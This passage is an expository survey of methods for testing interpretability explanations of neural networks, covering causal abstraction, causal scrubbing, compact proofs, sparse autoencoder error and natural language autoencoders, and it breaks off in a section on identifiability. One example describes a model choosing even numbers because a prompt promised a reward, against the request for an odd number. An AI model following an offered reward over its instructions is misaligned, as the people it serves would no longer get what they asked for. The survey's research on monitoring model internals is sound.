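A circuit identifies parts of a network, but an explanation may also specify what each part computes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats such an explanation as a simple algorithm that leaves out the network's low-level details. The usual test is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on a "base" input and a "source" input, then patch the activation that supposedly holds an intermediate result from the source run into the base run. They make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether its output matches the network's.

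Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the explanation is that it computes $(a + b) + c$. On the base input $(1, 2, 3)$, the partial sum is 3 and the answer is 6. On the source input $(4, 5, 6)$, the partial sum is 9. Patching the source's partial sum into the base run should therefore give $9 + 3 = 12$.

If the patched activation holds only $a$, the answer will be $4 + 2 + 3 = 9$, and the explanation fails. But 12 is not conclusive. If the activation actually holds $b + c$, patching gives $1 + 11 = 12$ as well. A source whose numbers don't all differ from the base by the same amount can separate the two:

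| What the activation holds | Result with source (4, 5, 6) | Result with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 12 | 12 |
| $b + c$ | 12 | 15 |
| $a + c$ | 12 | 15 |
| $a$ only | 9 | 9 |
| The final total | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The test therefore needs many pairs of inputs. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of swaps for which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Even a perfect score covers only the states that swaps can produce, not every state the network could be in. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) proves that passing the interchange tests amounts to the algorithm and network matching on a restricted set of states. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also points out that a copy of the whole network would get a perfect score without explaining anything.

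Researchers also have to decide where in the network to swap. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), they need an alignment, which assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own block of the network's coordinates, because agreement between the algorithm and the network does not show where those variables are. Early researchers had to guess the alignment, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that a wrong guess can miss a structure that is there. *Parasite Features* (2026) points out that requiring each variable to have its own neurons is generally too strict, since networks spread information over many neurons.

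A method called distributed alignment search learns the alignment instead. It uses a reversible map $\phi$ to re-express the activations in new coordinates, swaps a block $S$ of those coordinates, and maps the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\left(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_S,\ \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\right)$$

Training adjusts $\phi$ until the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. In most studies $\phi$ is linear, which amounts to rotating the axes of the activation space.

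### Maps that can make almost any algorithm fit

The definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it.

The adding network shows roughly why. Suppose it computes $b + c$ first and never computes $a + b$. If its activations differ for every input, a powerful enough map can recover $a$, $b$ and $c$ from them, compute $a + b$ and store the result in one coordinate. After the swap, that coordinate holds a 9 from the source, while the others hold whatever else the map stored from the base, including $c = 3$. Natural inputs need not produce this combination, so the reverse map can send it to any activation that makes the later layers output 12. The explanation then passes the test even though the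 map, rather than the network, computed $a + b$.

The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must already solve the task. These conditions are fairly mild, although the third condition can fail in some language models.

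Sutter and colleagues went beyond the theorem by testing networks that could not do the task. Using a flexible non-linear map, they matched Pythia language models with random weights to an algorithm for the indirect-object task that first works out the order of the names, and reached 100% interchange accuracy. Flexible maps can also hide where a variable is. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network used its intermediate results. With non-linear maps, every layer scored almost perfectly.

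One useful check is to test the map on inputs that differ in kind from its training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy on the indirect-object task was low. The map had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find their order. Ordinary held-out examples are not enough for this check, because the maps in the main experiments generalised to those.

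Another reply is to allow only linear maps. During training, a linear map's score followed the model's own performance much more closely than a non-linear map's did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may add something of their own. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. But small networks trained to repeat sequences store information that way, and a linear test could reject a correct explanation of them.

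Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case whether to assume linear storage. Without a good reason to expect it, researchers have to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, as they do with probes. A random network is a useful control here too.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the indirect-object study, published *Causal Scrubbing* in 2022. It describes a test that makes as many swaps as the explanation allows. Suppose a network receives three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The explanation is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results, while part C and the third number are irrelevant.

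1. Choose an input, such as $(5, 6, 7)$.
2. Replace A's activation with one from another input whose first number is also greater than 3, such as $(8, 0, 4)$. Do the same for B, using an input whose second number is greater than 3.
3. Replace C's activation with one from a random input.
4. Apply the same rule to whatever feeds into A and B, working back to the input, so that even the numbers A supposedly ignores come from somewhere else.
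5. Run D on the resulting mixture and compare its answer with the right one.

If the explanation is correct, the network should perform as well as before, even though its activations come from many different inputs. The score is

$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

where $L$ is the loss, a measure of error. The normal network scores 100%, and a network whose answers have no connection with the correct labels scores 0%.

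This test is close to the definition of completeness given earlier, since it changes what the explanation omits while keeping what it includes fixed. It also detects the redundant smile unit, because half of the neutral faces start smiling if $u_2$ comes from a random code.

The team tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether brackets match, as in "(())". They had an account of which heads performed which checks. Two versions that gave details for only some of the heads recovered 88% and 84% of the transformer's performance, while the full account recovered 72%. An account that explains less can score higher because a more specific one allows more swaps and so has more ways to fail.

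Researchers tested a popular explanation of induction in a two-layer language model. In induction, the model predicts "B" after "A" if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. The standard account of the heads involved scored only 35%. The team then revised the account to let these heads compare three consecutive words instead of one and to include further routes for information, which raised the score to 86%. The low score led them to mechanisms that the simpler account had missed.

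Some false explanations still pass. One reason is that two features may always occur together in the data, in which case the test can't tell which of them the network detects. Another is that errors can cancel out. Suppose a network's answer contains two noise terms, $n_1$ and $n_2$, that are always equal and are $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The average squared error from the noise is

$$\mathbb{E}[(n_1 + n_2)^2] = 4$$

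If the test takes the two terms from different inputs, they sometimes cancel and the average falls to 2, so the scrubbed network does better than the real one. An explanation that also leaves out something important, adding 2 to the average, would then score exactly 100%. Something similar can happen when a model contains parts that counteract a rule of thumb. On inputs where the rule works, ignoring those parts improves performance and offsets other omissions.

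Redwood Research suggests letting an opponent add detail to the explanation in whatever way changes the score most. If the explanation includes everything that matters, the opponent should have little to add. The method swaps activations only between inputs that agree exactly on a variable, so it handles continuous quantities badly, and some inputs have no match in the data.

A middling score is also hard to interpret. Months later, one of the developers commented, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and was unsure whether an explanation that recovers half of the performance is mostly right with a few gaps or basically wrong. The developer proposed judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail.

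### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Causal scrubbing fills in what the explanation omits with random examples. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some number $b$. Wherever the explanation leaves a quantity open, the proof must allow for the value that would hurt performance most.

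Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one layer with one attention head, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. They found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number and then copies what it attends to, so the output is nearly always the largest number.

We can prove a network's exact accuracy without understanding how it works by running it on all $64^4$ sequences, nearly 17 million of them. Proving that its accuracy is at least 0% takes no work at all. The aim is a short proof that still guarantees high accuracy.

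| Proof | Understanding used | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | None | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | How the network splits into separate paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the account of attention and copying | Nearly all of it | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up the parts | Nearly all of it | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

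Splitting the network into paths reduced the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Using the rest of the explanation reduced the computation by another factor of 16 but made the guarantee much weaker.

The last two rows differ because a proof's result depends on how much information it uses about how the parts fit together. Suppose one part of a network adds $y$ to the right answer's score and another subtracts $y$, where $y$ is 0 or 1. Together they always contribute 0. A proof that considers each part separately must allow for the first adding 0 while the second subtracts 1, a loss that never happens.

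Gross and colleagues also compared networks under the same type of proof. Some of the shorter proofs treat attention as if it depended only on the size of the numbers, and the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks where this was closer to true. The strength of the guarantee can therefore indicate how faithful an explanation is when the proofs are of similar length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the method can evaluate any causal-mechanistic explanation, however it was produced, as long as the explanation can be turned into a program that computes a guarantee.

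A weak guarantee doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is wrong. Networks contain small irregularities that look like noise and may largely cancel out in practice. Without a reason why they cancel, a proof has to assume the worst case, in which they all add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices separately, the worst-case error for their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. This is a serious obstacle for large models, where worst-case errors can multiply across many more layers. Researchers have since applied compact proofs to networks that learned group operations, but those networks are small too.

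### Rebuilding an output by hand

None of these tests needs a person to understand the explanation. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested understanding directly by asking people to operate a generator. The program draws two random codes, $z$ and $z'$, and shows the outputs $x = g(z)$ and $x' = g(z')$. The user gets a control for each latent dimension and adjusts $z$ until the first output is close enough to the second:

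$$d(x, x') \le \varepsilon$$

where $d$ measures the difference between the outputs. The program records every adjustment, and after trying for a set time without success, the user may move on.

One dataset consists of curves made by adding a wave to a straight line. A good generator has separate dimensions for the line's slope and height and for the wave's size, frequency and starting point, so users can set the slope first and then fit the wave. If the dimensions are entangled, correcting the slope may also change the frequency, and users have to keep readjusting what they had already set.

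Ross and colleagues compared interactive reconstruction with a simpler task in which people saw an output and guessed the value of one hidden dimension, given examples of what that dimension does. Interactive reconstruction distinguished entangled from disentangled models much more reliably, probably because people must handle all the dimensions at once and can't succeed by understanding one and ignoring its interactions with the rest. On handwritten digits, it also showed differences between training methods that researchers had long believed to differ in interpretability but had never compared with real users.

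Ross and colleagues accept that people can complete the task without understanding the model, for example by trial and error, so speed and reliability matter more than eventual success. The result also depends on $d$ and $\varepsilon$, since users have no reason to learn about differences that the program doesn't count. The task covers the whole route from code to output but doesn't test whether users understand the steps in between, so someone could learn to produce any curve on request without knowing anything about the layers that draw it.

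## How much does an explanation leave out?

Explanations of large models nearly always have a remainder, a part of the activations or behaviour that they don't account for. To measure it, researchers often rebuild the activations from the explanation and compare them with the real ones. If $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt version of $h$ and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, the fraction of variance explained is

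$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is no better than always guessing the average scores 0.

An explanation can account for almost all of a layer's variance and still miss something that determines the output. Suppose a layer of a face generator has two independent units. The first, $h_1$, sets the background brightness and has a variance of 99. The second, $h_2$, is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so its variance is 1, and the face smiles exactly when $h_2$ is $+1$. An explanation that describes $h_1$ perfectly and replaces $h_2$ with its average, 0, accounts for $1 - 1/100 = 0.99$ of the variance but is useless for predicting smiles. An explanation that describes only $h_2$ accounts for 0.01 of the variance and predicts every smile.

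The score also depends on the scale of the units. If we multiply $h_2$ by 10 and make the next layer divide it by 10, the generator produces exactly the same pictures. But $h_2$ now has a variance of 100, so the first explanation's score falls from 0.99 to $99/199$, or about 0.50. The score changes because variance explained doesn't account for how later layers use the activations.

### What the remainder does to the output

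A more direct test is to put $\hat{h}$ in place of $h$, let the model finish its computation, and see how much worse it does. For language models, the usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers often convert this into a score called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rebuilt}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

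It has the same form as the causal scrubbing score, except that the zero point is the loss after ablating the layer.

This choice of zero point makes high scores easy to get. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 with the rebuilt activations and to 13 when the layer is set to zero. The loss recovered is $1 - 1/11$, or about 91%, even though the typical probability of the right token has fallen from about 14% ($e^{-2}$) to 5% ($e^{-3}$). If the zero point were instead the loss with the layer set to its average, and that loss were 7, the same rebuilt activations would score 80%.

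The rise in loss is also hard to interpret by itself, because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. A poor model can lower its loss by half a point by learning common words and simple grammar. Near a model's best performance, the same improvement may require a great deal of knowledge and skill. Loss typically falls with the amount of computation $C$ used in training roughly as

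$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the lowest loss that any amount of training could reach. Take $L_\infty = 1$ and $b = 0.1$ as an illustration. Going from a loss of 2.0 to 1.5 halves the distance to the minimum, which takes $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as much computation. Going from 5.0 to 4.5 takes only $(4/3.5)^{10}$, or about 4, times as much.

Researchers can measure how much an explanation leaves out by comparing the model's performance with that of a model trained with less computation. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites a finding that when a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with only 10% of the computation. The autoencoder had 16 million features and replaced activations at only one place in the model. An explanation that covers many layers would need many autoencoders,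 and their errors could accumulate.

The conversion is rough because it requires a reliable curve for smaller models, and an autoencoder that fails this test may still find useful features. Researchers can also reduce the rise in loss. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports a significant reduction from a short extra round of training in which the autoencoder also learns to preserve the model's outputs. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* instead adjusts the language model to suit the autoencoder. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to explain the original model, because the explanation then fits an altered one.

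Yeh and colleagues apply a similar formula to lists of named concepts in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They measure how strongly each concept is present in a classifier's activations, learn a map from these concept scores back to activations, and let the rest of the network make its prediction. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) explains that the completeness score subtracts the accuracy of random guessing, so that useless concepts score 0:

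$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{network}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

If the network is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 10% of the time, and predictions from the concepts alone are right 74% of the time, the score is $64/80 = 0.8$. A low score suggests that the list of concepts is incomplete, so users can try adding more.

A companion method, ConceptSHAP, divides the score among the concepts according to how much each one adds to combinations of the others. If two concepts are identical and either one alone scores 0.8, each gets 0.4, although removing only one would not change the score.

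A high completeness score, like high probe accuracy, can come from association alone. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that, for one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, the main part of the score depends only on how well the concept predicts the network's answer.

### Patterns in the errors

The error of a sparse autoencoder, $e = h - \hat{h}$, might be little more than noise, in which case leaving it out would matter less. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that it has a good deal of structure. They took autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models, fitted the best linear map $B$ from the activation to the error, and split the error into two parts:

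$$e = Bh + n$$

The linear part, $Bh$, accounted for 15–72% of the variation in the error, and often for about half. For example, if an autoencoder for the face generator ignores $h_2$, its error is $(0, h_2)$, which a linear map can predict perfectly from the activation. Engels and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large regions of the activation space. Larger autoencoders also mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

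Larger autoencoders, which have room for more features, reduced the linear part of the remainder. But in the middle layers, the nonlinear part $n$ stayed roughly constant when the number of features active at once remained about the same. If that trend continues, making autoencoders larger will never remove $n$. In some other layers $n$ decreased slightly, so the trend may not hold everywhere.

Engels and colleagues then tried to explain the errors by training a new autoencoder on each part. The autoencoder for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, but they suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features than the linear part. The nonlinear part still affects the model's performance, since adding either part of the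 error back to the reconstruction lowered the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

These errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same size, but apparently no more than equally large shifts from one real activation towards another. Wes Gurnee found the difference from random changes, which seemed to show that autoencoders lose especially important information. Two later studies used shifts between real activations as the comparison instead, and the difference disappeared.

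### Explanations that keep their remainder

An explanation can give the remainder a place of its own instead of discarding it. Esser, Rombach and Ommer, in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, translate a latent code $z$ into named parts with a reversible network $T$:

$$T(z) = (\tilde{z}_0, \tilde{z}_1, \dots, \tilde{z}_K), \qquad z = T^{-1}(\tilde{z}_0, \dots, \tilde{z}_K)$$

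Each part from $\tilde{z}_1$ to $\tilde{z}_K$ stands for a concept, and $\tilde{z}_0$ is a residual that contains everything else. The network learns a concept such as "digit" from pairs of images that share a digit. Training requires the digit part to be similar for both images and the other parts to be unrelated. Because $T$ is reversible, the translation loses no information, and a user can change one part and convert the result back into an ordinary code.

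For an autoencoder of coloured handwritten digits with a 64-number code, Esser and colleagues assigned 12 numbers to the digit, 19 to the colour and the remaining 33 to a residual, which holds whatever the named concepts don't cover. Their formula always gives the residual at least as large a share as any named concept, so its size doesn't show that about half of the code is unexplained. The residual does contain meaningful information, though. When they combined the residual from one animal picture with the species from another, the new animal looked in the same direction as the first, because gaze direction had not been named as a concept and so was part of the residual.

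Perfect reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that each named part represents only the concept it is named for. In a version that learned without labelled concepts, Esser and colleagues found a direction for beards by averaging differences between examples. Moving along it changed the apparent gender in three of the four faces they show, because beards and gender are strongly correlated in the training pictures.

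In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic keep the unexplained part visible in their explanations of language models. They replaced a model's MLP layers with a large set of sparse features trained to reproduce the layers' outputs. In an 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so this figure doesn't include the easiest cases.

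An attribution graph explains what the model does on one particular prompt, using arrows to show how strongly each feature affects later ones. The graph also includes the replacement model's errors as "error nodes". With these corrections, and with the attention patterns held fixed, the graph's output is guaranteed to match the original model's exactly, however bad the features are. Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so the graph shows what an error affects but not what caused it.

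Two scores measure how much the graph relies on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the words of the prompt through features. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from something other than an error node, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from feature A and 20% from an error node, while A gets half of its input from the prompt and half from another error node. Only $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ of the influence can be traced back to the prompt, so the replacement score is 0.4. The completeness score is

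$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.8} \approx 0.67$$

It is higher because it gives credit for explaining the last step even when an earlier step remains unexplained.

Neither score measures everything the graph leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the words "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it correctly continued with "DAG". In the graph, "National" has hardly any influence on the output. They suspect that it mainly affects where the model directs its attention, which the graph takes as given. The full graphs are also too large to read, so the team removes the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

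### Replacing features with their descriptions

People usually understand a sparse autoencoder's features through short written descriptions, which leave out still more. To try to measure how much, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, gave a language model a feature's description and a piece of text, and had it predict whether the feature was active and how strongly. If the descriptions included everything important, replacing the autoencoder's own numbers with these predictions wouldn't change the original model's behaviour much. In preliminary experiments, replacing the numbers for all the features almost completely destroyed the model's performance.

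EleutherAI then tested the steps separately, using an autoencoder with about 131,000 features for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 8B, which read the descriptions, identified only 42% of the active features on average, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B identified 44%. The smaller model correctly classified about 90% of the inactive features. But only about 50 features are active at a time, so a 10% error rate on the rest adds roughly 13,000 false features to about 21 correct ones. EleutherAI estimates that the descriptions would have to rule out at least 99.9% of the inactive features before the model could produce coherent text.

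The reader also predicted the strength of activation poorly. Even among features that were active, its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.21 with the true values. It was better at recognising strongly active features, which matter most to the output, so the descriptions contain some of the most useful information. Newer models would probably make better predictions, but they can't recover details that the descriptions lack, such as how active a feature described as "words about sport" should be on "chess".

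### Describing an activation in a paragraph

Natural language autoencoders do without a fixed list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them at Anthropic in May 2026. The system consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer, $V$, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, $R$, reads only that text, $t$, and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises

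$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{t \sim V(h)}\,\|h - R(t)\|^2$$

Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. This warm start typically reaches an FVE of 0.3–0.4.
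2. The verbalizer writes new explanations and receives a higher reward when the reconstructor gets closer to the original activation. The reconstructor keeps learning from these explanations, and a penalty stops the verbalizer's language from drifting too far from the warm start.

The finished autoencoders reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.6–0.8. This is a strong result for a few paragraphs of ordinary English, but it leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained.

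The loss does not require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text even as their FVE kept rising. The later versions seem to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text, because paraphrasing it, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduced the FVE only slightly.

To find out whether an explanation described something the model used, the researchers edited it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which it would normally follow with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the reconstructor on both versions, and took the difference:

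$$\Delta = R(t_{\text{edited}}) - R(t_{\text{original}})$$

Steering the model strongly enough with this difference stopped it from writing "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change the rhyme.

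The experiment is good evidence that the activation contained something like a plan to rhyme with "rabbit", but weaker evidence for the rest of the explanation, which quoted lines that were not in the prompt, such as "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer." Both versions of the explanation included these invented lines, so their effects would largely cancel out when the researchers subtracted one reconstruction from the other.

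Another weakness is that an edit containing the word "mouse" might just make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem. A prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but also said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanation to say that even numbers earned a penalty, without telling the model to write an odd number. Steering with the difference made odd answers much more common and worked better than using a random vector.

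### False claims in good reconstructions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims in the explanations. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific source that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more often correct than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable. The researchers therefore read the explanations for themes and check them with other methods.

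Explanations can help researchers find the cause of a model's odd behavior. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began. That led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in another language.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A language model that saw only an explanation picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. Yet the text so far contradicted or did not support between 76.3% and 92.6% of the claims in the explanations. In one example, the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation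 contains three different invented names.

Some unsupported claims may correctly describe the activation. The text before the couplet's second line doesn't mention a rabbit, so a judge who saw only that text might mark "rabbit" as unsupported, even though it was the most informative word in the explanation. This reasoning can't justify the singer's three names.

In two studies, better reconstruction did not make the explanations more truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. They had some reason to expect it to fall, since deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. When Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders themselves, false claims and writing errors became more common as the FVE rose.

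Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, whom Lek and colleagues cite, tested this in the summer of 2026 by changing the warm start. They trained two autoencoders on activations from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. The first learned from Claude's usual guesses. For the second, they asked Claude to guess what the model was thinking about, then write something related but false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of each autoencoder's claims were "plausible", meaning true of the text. For a passage about greyhounds, "the text is about dogs" would be plausible.

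| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when its explanations are false. The autoencoder with the false start did almost as well as the ordinary one, though nearly everything it wrote was wrong. The second stage of training made its claims only slightly more plausible, and made the ordinary autoencoder's claims less plausible.

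For example, suppose a verbalizer writes "This is about dogs" for every text about cats and "This is about cats" for every text about dogs. The reconstructor can learn the swap and recover the activations as well as it could from true statements. Zhang and Turner also showed that training removes text that carries no information. When they taught a verbalizer to end every explanation by saying that Carthage must be destroyed, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. But a false statement that varies with the activation gives the reconstructor useful information, so training would not remove it for lack of information.

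The initial false explanations did contain some truth, however. Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else, and the paragraph about the last token is by far the most important for reconstruction. An autoencoder trained on that paragraph alone reached an FVE of 0.67. This small amount of truth may account for most of the high FVE, in which case the verbalizer didn't need an elaborate code like the one for cats and dogs. Either way, the high FVE is weak evidence that the other claims are true.

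The study is also limited by its use of one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic's standard set-up uses. Larger autoencoders can do better. For Anthropic's Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about particular names and 24% of claims about details. But its FVE was 0.61, lower than for either of Zhang and Turner's autoencoders. Plausibility also concerns the text, so even a plausible claim may be wrong about what the model was computing.

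Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether the text describes it correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this with an experiment on 40 conversations. The true account of an activation scored better on a reconstruction-based measure than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored better than fluent versions of the same account with one, two or four false claims only 56–64% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

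A true statement can also fail to improve reconstruction. In an example from Lek and colleagues, an activation points right, left, up or down with equal probability. The statement "it is horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the statement doesn't improve the reconstructor's best single guess. If the activation and the guess both have length 1, the expected squared error is 2 with or without the statement.

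Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text, and rewards the verbalizer when its text helps to remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the text "it is horizontal" shows that it came from "right". On the three models that Lek and colleagues tested, Flow-NLA kept most of the explanations' usefulness and reduced the share of contradicted or unsupported claims. The best result was for Gemma-3-12B, where the share fell from 77.8% to 60.8%.

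## Can two different explanations pass the same tests?

Reconstructions from Zhang and Turner's two verbalizers were almost equally good, although one verbalizer wrote almost nothing true. Explanations that pass stricter tests, including interventions, can also disagree. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence singles it out, apart from harmless differences such as the order of its features. Explanations that the evidence can't distinguish form an equivalence class. New evidence can distinguish between them, but sometimes no evidence of the available kind will.

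### Turning the code by 45 degrees

Suppose a decoder draws a room from two independent numbers, $z_1$ for the brightness of the wall and $z_2$ for the brightness of the floor, each drawn from the standard bell curve. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The cloud of codes is round, so turning it makes no difference to its shape, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are again independent draws from the standard bell curve. We can build a second decoder that takes $u$, undoes the turn, and then draws the room as before:

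$$z_1 = \frac{u_1 - u_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The two models produce the same rooms with exactly the same probabilities. In the second model, raising $u_1$ brightens the wall and the floor together, while raising $u_2$ brightens the floor and darkens the wall. Someone who varied each number and named what changed would find "wall brightness" and "floor brightness" in the first model, and "overall brightness" and "contrast" in the second. No number of pictures could show which pair of factors produced them.

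Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem isn't limited to bell curves. Take any code made of two or more independent continuous numbers. There are infinitely many reversible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ and, almost everywhere,

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

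This condition means that changing any one number in $z$ changes every number in $f(z)$. A method that learns only from unlabelled data can't distinguish a model based on $z$ from one based on $f(z)$. If it perfectly separates the factors of one model, it must mix up the factors of the other.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, but separating factors might be easier on real data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that training may favour one solution over the others. To see how much this helps in practice, Locatello's team trained more than 12,000 models, using six types of VAE designed to separate factors, seven sets of simple images, and 50 random seeds for each setting (the seed determines a model's starting weights). The type of VAE explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Adding the strength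 of the penalty that encourages separation brought this to 59%, and the rest came from the seed. The team found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. Settings that worked well on one dataset matched or beat random settings on another only about 59% of the time.

Someone who already has a trained generator is in a better position, because they can change $u_1$ and see what happens to the room. That experiment shows what this model's axes do, but not whether the model has discovered the factors behind its training data.

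### Information that rules out the rotation

An extra label can be enough. Suppose each picture comes with a note of whether a lamp near the wall was on. With the lamp off, the brightness of the wall and of the floor each have a variance of 1. With the lamp on, the wall's variance rises to 4 and the floor's stays at 1, so that

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u_1, u_2) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z_2) - \mathrm{Var}(z_1)}{2} = \frac{1 - 4}{2} = -1.5$$

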